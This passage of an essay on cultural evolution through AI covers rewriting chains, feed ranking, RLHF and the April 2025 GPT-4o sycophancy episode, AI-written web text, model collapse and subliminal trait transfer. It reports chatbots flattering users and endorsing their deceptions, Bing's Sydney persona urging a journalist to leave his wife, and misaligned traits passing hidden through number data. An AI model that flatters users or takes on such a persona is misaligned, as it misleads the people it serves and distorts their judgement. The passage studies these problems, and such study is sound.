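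Brinkmann and colleagues warn that people may have left some strategies unexplored for good reasons, such as ethical ones. A machine that searches without human habits also has no ethical limits on its search unless its designers build them into the score it optimizes.

### What a language model keeps when it retells a story

Language models pass on stories, news and advice more often than winning strategies. To study how people do this, psychologists have long had them retell stories in chains, as in the experiments on bloodletting. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, repeated five such studies with ChatGPT in place of people. They asked it to summarise a story, then to summarise that summary, and repeated this once or more, with five chains for each story.

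ChatGPT kept the same kinds of information that people kept in the original studies. The table gives the estimated advantage of each kind, in percentage points of the original information retained.

| Kept more often | Kept less often | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Threats, such as shoes that can cause sprained ankles | Other negative or neutral details | 52 |
| Social information, such as an affair | Non-social information, such as the weather | 32 |
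| Negative events | Positive events | 12 |
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that do not | 6 |

It also tended to make ambiguous events negative. In the original story, for example, a man took an old woman's bag, which could be a kindness or a theft.

Evolution may have given people these tendencies because missing a danger was worse than raising a false alarm. ChatGPT did not evolve this way, and Acerbi and Stubbersfield think it acquired the tendencies from its training text, which consists largely of what people chose to write down and repeat. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of research on cultural transmission, concludes from the match between ChatGPT's biases and people's that the biases seen in laboratories also operate in everyday human culture.

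This overlap is evidence against the idea that machines will favour a quite different set of variants from people. However, it gives little reason to think that the variants they favour will benefit people. A warning about sprained ankles is useful to someone buying shoes, but gossip and stereotypes survive for reasons unrelated to whether they help anyone. ChatGPT showed the same tendency as people to keep such material whether or not it was useful.

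ChatGPT also differed from people in what it kept. It favoured gossip over ordinary social information, whereas people kept both equally well. People's early retellings kept more details that broke stereotypes, but ChatGPT dropped these from the first summary onwards. Most of the change happened in that first summary, so a reader who asks for one summary of an article already gets most of the effect.

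The instruction also matters, because a model told to shorten a story can do little except leave things out. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* counted what retellers added as well as what they kept. People invented more than ChatGPT, and some switched to another character's point of view partway along the chain. But 1,068 human raters found that the overall emotion of the stories stayed fairly stable. This suggests that retellers can keep the negative details and still balance them with new material, which a study that counts only surviving details would miss.

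### Where repeated rewriting settles

Language models may pull texts towards attractors, as human minds do, and Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, devised a way to measure this. They passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 rewrites, using six models and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They then fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text from the same property of the original:

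final value = I + s × starting value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the whole chain brings texts ever closer to the attractor's position, I/(1 − s). The attractor's strength is 1 − s.

Suppose the property is reading difficulty, measured in years of schooling, and the line has intercept I = 9 and slope s = 0.25. The attractor is then at 9/0.75 = 12 years, with a strength of 0.75. A scholarly text that requires 20 years of schooling ends the first chain at 14, and a children's story that requires 4 years ends it at 10. After a second chain, the texts are at 12.5 and 11.5 years. If s were 1 and I were 0, both texts would keep their original reading difficulty and there would be no attractor.

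Perez and colleagues found an attractor in every combination of model and instruction they tried. Rude and hateful language disappeared fastest. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they only rephrased it, so freedom to invent made the results more alike. Two models tended to shorten texts and two others lengthened them. An attractor therefore depends on both the model and its instruction, and a different company's model may change the same text in another direction.

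One weakness of this measure is that a straight line can describe only one attractor. With two of the models, the texts separated into a cheerful group and a gloomy group. If half of all texts ended at +0.9 on a mood scale and half at −0.9, regardless of how they began, the formula would give a strong attractor at zero, where no text ended.

*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found a more complicated pattern. When models paraphrased texts 15 times in a row, the results often alternated between two sets of wordings. Switching between models or instructions disrupted this alternation only slightly. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) reports similar convergence when a model repeatedly revised computer code to make it more readable.

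Testing a model once can give a poor idea of how it behaves over a long chain of rewrites. In one comparison by Perez and colleagues, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B after one rewrite, but after nine rewrites Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic than Mistral-7B's. A company that checked only single answers would have chosen the wrong model for a system where AI agents pass messages to one another.

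These chains show only how texts change as they are passed along. They cannot show that harmful texts outcompete harmless ones, because every text again has exactly one successor. Whether a text helps its readers doesn't affect how it changes, so the form it settles into depends on how companies trained the model and what the user asked for. Some changes are good for people, such as the loss of hateful language, but they don't happen because readers benefit.

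### What a newer model does to facts and feelings

The models in those studies are now old. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran much longer chains with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each of 100 steps, a fresh copy of the model received a message and an instruction to share the message's important parts with the next AI agent. The researchers repeated each chain 100 times.

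| Original text | After 100 steps, on average |
|---|---|
| News article with 26 facts and details in 195 words | About 9 of them in about 50 words |
| Ten versions of a text on sweeteners, from very hesitant (2.4 out of 10 for certainty) to very sure (7.2) | All close to 4.4 |
| Balanced account of three views on data privacy | 0.9 of the three views |
| Post full of capitals and exclamation marks (6.75 out of 7 for emotion) | 3.65 |

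The final messages contained about 18 of the tracked details per 100 words, compared with 13 in the original, so although facts were lost, the model had mostly done what a summary should do. It is more worrying that quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt usually vanished within a few steps, while the name of the city always survived. If half of all expressions of doubt disappear at each step, only an eighth remain after three. Even a short chain can therefore turn a councilman's guess that a budget will probably rise into a plain statement that it will.

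The convergence in certainty makes the problem worse. A well-tested finding that starts with a certainty of 7 and a speculation that starts at 2.5 both end up near 4.4, so the reader can no longer tell which deserves more trust. Both claims have become less useful, even though neither has spread at the other's expense.

The chains also changed how the texts presented disagreement. The original text on privacy described what different people think, but the final version was often a list of factors to consider. Every original text included the point that each approach has drawbacks, but only 59% of the final versions did. The model's output seldom favored one side, so a check for political bias would have missed most of these changes.

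When several arguments shared one text, they competed for space. Ghafouri and Ferrara used arguments about housing and campus speech, which they classed as strong or weak based on earlier research into what people find persuasive. On average, strong arguments kept 25% of their content and weak ones kept 14%. Arguments for and against the proposals survived about equally well. The environmental case for building apartments kept 34% of its content when it was the only argument in the text, but 14% when it appeared with stronger ones.

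If each argument is a separate variant, this is selection for what people find convincing. That may be good when convincing arguments are also sound, but the researchers considered the weak arguments valid too, and a consideration can be important without being the first to come to mind. The result fits better with arguments spreading whether or not they help people than with arguments spreading because they help.

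People who read the final messages rated them as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them and found them less balanced. The messages had become less useful to readers while gaining a quality that could help them spread. This would be decoupling if people also pass on the texts they find most credible, but the ratings don't measure what people pass on.

### Do people and models have the same attractors?

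The studies of ChatGPT and Gemini can both be right, though their findings seem to conflict. ChatGPT in 2023 kept threats and bad news, as people do, while Gemini in 2026 toned down the strong emotion that tends to help messages spread among people. A model can do both, for example by reporting a sprained ankle in a calmer tone.

People and Gemini may differ in how their retellings change a text's certainty. When people retell a text, it tends to lose its expressions of doubt and become more confident. Gemini's chains of retellings also made hesitant texts more confident, but they made very confident texts less so. Ghafouri and Ferrara compare their results with earlier studies of people that used other texts and instructions, which could explain part of the difference.

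Chatbot training could explain why the attractor is calmer. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. That training made texts shorter and harder to read, and it seemed to strengthen the pull away from toxic language. Attractors therefore depend partly on decisions that companies can change. This makes machine transmission easier to correct than a human habit, although one company's mistake could affect everyone who uses its model.

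Users can reduce the distortion as well. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models repeatedly translate English documents into other languages and back. Tighter instructions and less randomness in the output reduced the distortion but could not eliminate it. In an experiment reported in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, such as one for teenagers, and its answers to factual questions about them became steadily less accurate. An agent that forwarded the original article along with its own version would avoid much of this, because the next agent could consult the original.

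### Whether culture becomes less varied

Convergence in a chain suggests that AI could make writing and ideas more alike, but it is weak evidence about people who write with AI. A novelist who asks a chatbot for a plot adds her own characters and memories, and can reject the plot. The finding that people invent more than ChatGPT when they retell stories suggests that what they add matters, and that variety could fall if they left more of the retelling to a machine.

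Chatbots could improve each writer's stories while making stories as a whole less varied. If writers working alone choose equally among 20 plots, two stories picked at random share a plot 5% of the time. If half of the writers instead take their plot from a chatbot that always suggests one of the same two, the figure rises to about 16%. If those writers are divided among five chatbots, each with a different pair of plots, it is about 6%. This is another reason for Zhong and colleagues' proposal to train many AI models on different data.

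The best evidence on people creating with AI outside a laboratory comes from *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026), which analysed 130,882 images from 368 contests on the website Artbreeder. Each contest began with one image, and users combined and altered one another's work with an image generator. The images became less novel, simpler and more alike over time, and seemed to gather around themes such as steampunk scenes and alien buildings.

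The effects at each step were very small. An image made one standard deviation later in a contest was about 0.01 standard deviations less novel and less complex, after allowing for the images it came from. Small changes can add up, because simpler images have simpler descendants. But the study did not compare these contests with ones in which people worked without AI, and chains of people also simplify what they pass on, so either the generator or the people may have caused the convergence.

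In the contests, the images people liked also differed somewhat from the ones they remixed. An image one standard deviation more novel than another received about 4% more likes but about 1% fewer remixes. An image one standard deviation more complex received about 7% fewer remixes. Youngblood and colleagues suggest that simple images are easier to modify, just as musicians often sample plain drum breaks. Images have descendants through remixes, so the images people liked most were not quite the ones that shaped later images. But the differences are small and the model explains little about remixing, so this is weak evidence.

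The study also suggests a way to maintain variety. Combining images that differed more from each other produced more novel results, and contests with more participants produced more novel images, though simpler ones. Such combinations are impossible in a chain where each user or model sees only the last version.

The rewriting chains removed both insults and dissenting views, and fewer people would miss the insults, so less variety is not always a loss. Less variety also weakens selection, whose effect on welfare depends on how much variants differ in how they affect people. Harmful and helpful variants would both spread more slowly, and a society that had settled on a mistake would have fewer alternatives to learn from.

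Machines can add variety as well as reduce it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* reports that adding a few bots that behaved at random helped groups of people coordinate. The games of AlphaGo, a far more capable program, led professionals to try moves that neither they nor the program had played before. The professionals could test each new move by playing it, but a new idea about how to live is much harder to test.

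## Machines that choose what spreads

People can test an idea only after they come across it, and on most large platforms a ranking program determines what they come across. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* calls such programs cultural gatekeepers. They affect how many new hosts each variant gains, so they act on w in Price's equation. They are also the best place to measure decoupling, because a researcher can record what the program selected and then ask the people who saw it what they thought of it.

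### How a feed ranks posts

X (2026) has published an outline of the program behind its "For You" feed. When someone opens the app, the program:

1. collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and searches the rest of the platform for posts that match the user's history
2. removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts
3. predicts the probability of each of 15 actions, such as liking the post, replying to it, pausing on it or blocking its author
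4. multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results
5. lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, and shows the posts that score highest

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

The choice of weights matters a great deal. The company, then called Twitter, published a set in 2023. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, a like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply 27 times as much, and a reply that the author answered 75 times as much. Here is how two posts would score with those weights and invented probabilities.

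| Predicted action | Weight | Photo of a sunset | Insult to a political party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 3% |
| Retweet | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Reply | 27 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Total score | | 0.27 | 0.99 |

The insult scores more than three times as high, although the reader is less than a third as likely to like it. An angry reply counts as much as a grateful one. But if a click on "not interested" had a weight of −50, and the insult had a 2% chance of getting one, the insult would lose one point and fall below the sunset.

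In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Arvind Narayanan welcomed the high weight that Twitter's 2023 formula gave negative feedback. He was also glad that the formula seemed to ignore whether people paused on a post, since people stare at trashy posts they would never share. X's 2026 list of predicted actions, however, includes pausing.

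### Why people stay on feeds they do not enjoy

A platform could serve people badly even if its owners cared only about its users' happiness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips or been hoping someone would take them away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

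In their model, an impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the last one was tempting enough. Otherwise, a thoughtful self decides whether to stay. The thoughtful self also decides whether to open the app, knowing how the impulsive self behaves.

Suppose a woman gets 2 points of benefit from each post until she has had enough, and nothing from later posts. Each post also takes time worth 1 point to her. If each post tempts her to view another with probability p, she will view an average of p/(1 − p) more posts after she has had enough.

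| Feed | Posts she benefits from | p | Further posts | Total posts | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| More tempting | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| More worthwhile | 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 21 | 19 |
| Most tempting | 10 | 0.95 | 19 | 29 | −9 |

The second and third feeds hold her attention for about the same time, but one is nearly worthless to her and the other is twice as good as the original. A company that measured only session length could hardly tell them apart. It might keep making the feed more tempting, with good results by that measure at every step, until she deleted the app. She would never see the 29 posts of the last feed, because her thoughtful self would not open it.

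What a user clicks on may differ from what she says she wants, and getting either may not improve her later well-being. She may click on a quarrel, say afterwards that she would rather not see such posts, and sleep just as well whether or not she sees them. She may also ask for more posts that agree with her and be no better off for getting them.

Companies know about some of these gaps. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Many reported that posts with high predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality. Facebook, for example, asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and the posts that reached the most people got more "bad" answers than average.

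However, favouring quality can increase use of a platform in the long run. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above a comparison group's after three months. Facebook removed some of its quality measures for a random group of users, who were more active a month later but less active two years later. A company that wants people to keep coming back therefore has some reason to look after them, but less reason to prevent harms that do not make them leave.

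### What Twitter's ranking selected

For each of 806 American users, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order without knowing which set each came from.

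| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with latest tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Whether the reader wants such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wants such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

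The last two rows estimate the selection term in Price's equation, with stated preference as z, if the latest tweets are treated as the population before selection and the engagement feed as the population after it. Overall, selection slightly favoured the tweets people said they wanted, but among political tweets it worked against them. The estimate is rough because the engagement feed also included tweets from accounts people did not follow.

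Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets each person said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it had fewer tweets from political opponents and less abuse of the reader's own side, but abuse of the other side hardly fell. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply, and people saw no more of their own side than before.

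### Trials that changed people's feeds

A tweet that annoys someone for a minute may do no lasting harm, so researchers have looked for longer-term effects by changing people's real feeds.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week before the 2024 election. In one group, the extension moved posts that expressed hatred of political opponents or contempt for democracy far down the feed. These people felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a comparison group did, on a 100-degree scale. In another group, the extension added such posts, and people became 2.5 degrees colder. Adding these posts also made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but this effect had gone by the final survey. Neither change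 had a clear effect on how much people used X.

A longer trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), found smaller effects. It tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. For example, one ranking moved compassionate and thoughtful posts up and insults down, and another added news from reliable sources. On average, hostility between parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of hostility to about the 49th. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, so X could have made its feed slightly less divisive while gaining more of its users' time.

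The new rankings did not improve people's well-being, their knowledge of the news or their empathy for opponents. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially when the ranking added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. This trial gives little reason to think that engagement ranking was doing much harm to people's welfare or that the alternatives improved it much.

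Turning off a ranking algorithm may not undo its earlier effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged, and their views on policy and current events became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Moving from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no such effect on users' views. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was turned off. Earlier trials on Facebook and Instagram had only turned the ranking off, so their null results do not show that it had no earlier influence on users.

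A change of political opinion is not itself a harm, and Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on hostility between parties or on well-being.

These trials probably miss part of the effect, because they changed what a few thousand people saw and left everyone else's feed alone. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that people who write posts also respond to rankings, because they want an audience. If angry posts get more attention, people will write more of them, and those posts will appear in chronological feeds too. Only a trial that changed the ranking for a whole country or platform could measure this.

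### Training on approval

Chatbots face a similar selection before anyone uses them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the company then trains the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. Brinkmann and colleagues compare the chatbot to a student who offers many solutions and the people to teachers who pick the best. They warn that this process can favour chatbots that please people, for instance by telling them untrue stories that fit their intuitions.

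The mathematics closely resembles natural selection. In a common version of the method, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

(odds that people prefer it)^(1/β)

where β controls how closely the chatbot must stay to its earlier behaviour. Suppose people prefer a flattering answer to a frank one 55% of the time, so the odds are 55 to 45, or 1.22. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.22 to the tenth power, or about 7.4. A chatbot that used to flatter people 20% of the time would then do so about 65% of the time. A slight preference among the raters has become a strong habit in the machine.

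This outcome is avoidable. Companies can tell raters to mark flattery down, or reward accuracy separately. But they have to notice the problem first.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI failed to notice the problem in time, and the update reached users on 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

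OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked good separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings had probably made the problem worse.

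Before the launch, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version; the restoration took about a day. It then promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the user numbers look good.

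The withdrawal shows that people can remove a harmful variant within days when it is easy to notice and one company controls every copy. But users' ratings had helped cause the problem, trial users' approval had helped get the variant released, and a milder version might have stayed in use.

### People prefer the flattering answer

Experiments suggest that users would not reliably complain about a milder version. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

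Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship. Yet they rated these answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

This is a direct example of decoupling if mending the relationship would have been good for them. Sometimes it would not have been good for them, since some people in a real conflict are right and don't owe an apology. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not what happened to their friendships.

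Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on political judgement in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. In three experiments with 3,285 people, conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more than one that disagreed with them. They also thought the agreeable one was unbiased and the other very biased, so asking users to report bias would not have solved the problem.

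Rathje and colleagues also found that people enjoyed the chatbot because it validated them, but their views became more extreme because it gave them one-sided facts. A company might therefore be able to keep the warmth people like and remove much of the damage to their judgement.

### Who decides which models survive

People also select among the models themselves. Users can cancel a subscription, companies can withdraw a model, and governments can ban some designs. A 2025 California law, for example, requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Brinkmann and colleagues expect this kind of selection to produce appealing apps whose effects on welfare vary.

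The case of GPT-4o was a test of whether such choices protect people. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, often under the slogan "keep4o". Some had used GPT-4o for creative work, and others said they had lost a friend or partner. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it went ahead despite another campaign to keep the model. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That is several hundred thousand people, and it understates how much people liked the model, because ChatGPT used a newer one by default and people who did not pay could not choose GPT-4o.

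The campaign kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. In evolutionary terms, users' attachment to the model had helped it survive. This could be a case of capture, in which a model gains defenders by making people dependent on it. But people also campaign to save a library or a good doctor's surgery, and a lonely person who talked to GPT-4o every evening may have been better off for it. The campaign would look much the same whether the model had captured its users or benefited them.

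Evidence from after GPT-4o's retirement could help distinguish these two possibilities. If GPT-4o had been good for its most attached users, they should have been lonelier or less well months later than similar people who had not used it. If it had been displacing their friends or distorting their judgement, they should have recovered after a few unhappy weeks. The users' distress in February could not settle the question, because people who give up cigarettes also feel worse at first.

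The retirement shows that users' attachment did not give them control over the company. That is only partly reassuring, because a company may drop a model for reasons other than its users' interests. Old models take computing power to run, and several families had sued OpenAI over suicides they blamed on conversations with ChatGPT. A company with lower running costs and no lawsuits might have kept the same model as long as people paid for it.

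Retiring a model also does not remove the features that people liked. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped the personality of its later models, which let people choose a warmer style. The variant that people selected may therefore have been the warmth, which continued in later models. If OpenAI kept the warmth and left out the sycophancy, selection by users did some good here. But this depended on OpenAI's tests, since users had shown that they could not reliably tell warmth from sycophancy. OpenAI could also retire GPT-4o only because it held the model's weights. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or a spiral persona that users copy from one chatbot to another.

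### Selection for customers and selection for machines

Feeds and chatbots still depend on people's attention, approval and money. In the two-host model, h stays close to 1, because a post that nobody reads or a chatbot that nobody uses soon disappears. This dependence gives people some protection. A feed that ruined its users within a month would lose them. Users' complaints ended the April update within days.

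In the model, harm always reduces an idea's spread through people, but commercial selection can break that assumption. The tempting feed held the woman's attention longer while leaving her worse off, up to the point where she quit. Within that range, f(a) rises with harm. Cheng and colleagues' participants likewise preferred the answers that made them less willing to mend their relationships. So selection can harm people precisely because it depends on them, since their attention and trust are worth capturing.

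This incentive would be absent if AI agents chose which texts to pass to one another and no person read or paid for the result. Flattering or enraging people would not help a text spread, so its effect on people should not influence selection unless they still had resources worth taking. For now, the clearest evidence of selection against people's interests comes from machines that compete for human customers.

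## Culture that circulates through AI systems

Feeds and chatbots need people to read, pay or approve. A cultural variant could spread without them if one AI system's output became another's input, which can happen in two main ways. In retrieval, a chatbot searches the web and writes its answer from the pages it finds, so a page posted in the morning can shape an answer that afternoon. In training, a company gathers text from the web and builds its next model from it, which takes months. Either way, text can have an effect without anyone reading it, although somebody usually has to put it online.

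### Glue, Sydney and an invented disease

Google's AI advice to put glue on pizza came back through retrieval after a journalist wrote about trying the recipe. The original Reddit joke, the journalist's article and screenshots of Google's later answers are all public. Google's AI cited the article as its source, so its earlier advice certainly fed into a later answer once. The amount of glue isn't evidence of this, because the original joke already gave an eighth of a cup. The process also needed people to write the joke, cook the pizza and ask about glue, and most of those who asked were probably checking whether Google had fixed the mistake.

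Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, is supposed to have reappeared in other chatbots through their training. In February 2023 it told the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Roose published the conversation, and many articles about it followed. In 2024 he reported that other companies' chatbots were describing him with suspicion, and that a version of Meta's Llama 3 had answered a question about him with a rant ending in "I hate Kevin Roose".

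Nobody disputes that Sydney's conversation with Roose took place or that the press covered it. The coverage almost certainly entered later training sets, though companies seldom publish what those contain. The weak step is the last one, the claim that the persona gained a new host. A model trained on articles about Sydney can continue the story when someone mentions Roose, much as an actor would. The persona would have a new host only if the model treated an ordinary user the way Sydney treated Roose.

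An experiment by Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) shows that this kind of effect is possible. They trained fairly small models from scratch with varying amounts of text about AI systems that behave badly or well. Extra text about bad behaviour made the models behave worse in tests, while extra text about good behaviour cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. The researchers deliberately added large amounts of this text, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary news coverage.

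The clearest evidence that chatbots pick up what people post comes from an invented eye condition. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) recounts that academics made up the condition in 2024 and described it in two papers on a preprint server, both so obviously bogus that hardly any doctor would have believed them. Chatbots later cited it as a real disorder to people seeking medical information. Nobody had heard of the condition before, so the chatbots must have got it from those papers or from something written about them. This is only half a loop, since people wrote the papers, but it shows that a cultural variant may need as little as two papers to end up in chatbots' answers.

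### How much of the new web AI writes

These loops matter more if AI writes a large part of what goes online. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran text from 5.1 million pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, through AI detectors and corrected for the detectors' errors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since.

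That figure covers every page in the crawl, including many that predate chatbots. Three other estimates are closer to the share of new text written with AI. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026, but on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Dolezal and colleagues (2026), cited by Pew Research Center, estimated the share at 35% for new material in the Internet Archive. The marketing firm Graphite looked only at articles and listicles, and its results appear in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

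| Estimate | What it covers | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since November 2022 | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, up to May 2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2025 to March 2026 | About half |

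The estimates in the first two rows are uncomfortably far apart for studies that used the same archive and shared a detector. Visokay and colleagues count lighter AI editing and correct for AI text that the detectors miss, which probably explains much of the gap. The third row is limited because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not typical.

The growth in the overall share of pages containing AI text gives a rough check on the figures for new text. Suppose that half the pages in the crawl are replaced each year, regardless of whether they contain AI text. For the overall share to rise from 16% to 24% in a year, about 32% of the new pages must contain AI text. If only 30% of pages are replaced, about 43% of the new ones must. Both replacement rates are invented. So the best current estimate is that AI writes or substantially edits between a third and a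 half of new English web pages.

Graphite's figure for the share of new pages with AI text has stayed flat since early 2025, while the share across the whole web keeps climbing. Both can happen at once, because if half of new pages contain AI text and a quarter of existing ones do, the overall share will keep rising toward a half.

Much of the AI text on the web is on sites that few people visit. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many important sites link to them. In the least connected group, which includes dog-walking services and roofing contractors, 27.5% of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6% in the most connected group. The two lowest groups accounted for almost four-fifths of the growth in AI text. A company that trains a model can give more weight to well-connected sites, so AI text may make up a smaller share of its training data than the quarter found across the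 web.

AI has already changed the average page. Words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve" and "testament", have more than doubled in frequency since 2023, according to Bestvater and colleagues. But word counts cannot distinguish pages written by chatbots from pages written by people who have picked up chatbots' habits. According to The Decoder, Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written texts were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human-written texts were.

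### Training on machine-made text

*Model collapse* is the loss of quality and variety that can occur when each generation of models is trained on the previous one's output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed this by training a small language model on Wikipedia text, then training each later model on its predecessor's output. Rare content vanished first. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

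Part of the cause is neutral drift. If a phrase appears in one sentence in 1,000 and the next model learns from 1,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. Once it is gone, no later model can learn it. This would almost never happen with a training set of a million sentences. But models also tend to use common wordings more often than those wordings appear in their training text, and a larger sample does not correct for that.

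In these experiments each generation's text mostly replaced the last. On the web, new pages join the old ones. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared the two cases mathematically in a simple statistical model. Let E be the error of the first model, trained on real data. If each generation's data replace the last, the error after n generations is

n × E

If the data accumulate, it is

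(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

After ten generations the error is ten times E in the first case and about 1.55 times E in the second. In the second case it never exceeds 1.65 times E, however many generations follow. Experiments with language models and image generators showed the same contrast. The result assumes that each model trains on all the accumulated data. A company with a fixed budget might have to train on a sample instead, and human text would make up a shrinking share of the data it samples from.

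A web that still gets plenty of human writing is unlikely to ruin the models that learn from it. A culture that passed only between machines would be more likely to ruin them. This is some evidence against the premise that AI can take over every human role in culture, but people are not the only source of correction. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from its own games and kept improving, because the rules of Go determined who had won. Machine culture should last best where something outside the machines tests it in this way, but customs and values have no such test.

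Personality may behave differently from vocabulary. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model a persona or belief, trained a second model on the first one's output, and repeated the process with further models to see whether the tendency would grow. An operation is *idempotent* if repeating it changes nothing further. As the title suggests, this process alone does not usually turn a slightly odd personality into a wildly odd one.

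### Traits and conventions without people

Traits can also pass from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers and trained a second model on what remained. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Misaligned behaviour could pass through numbers in the same way.

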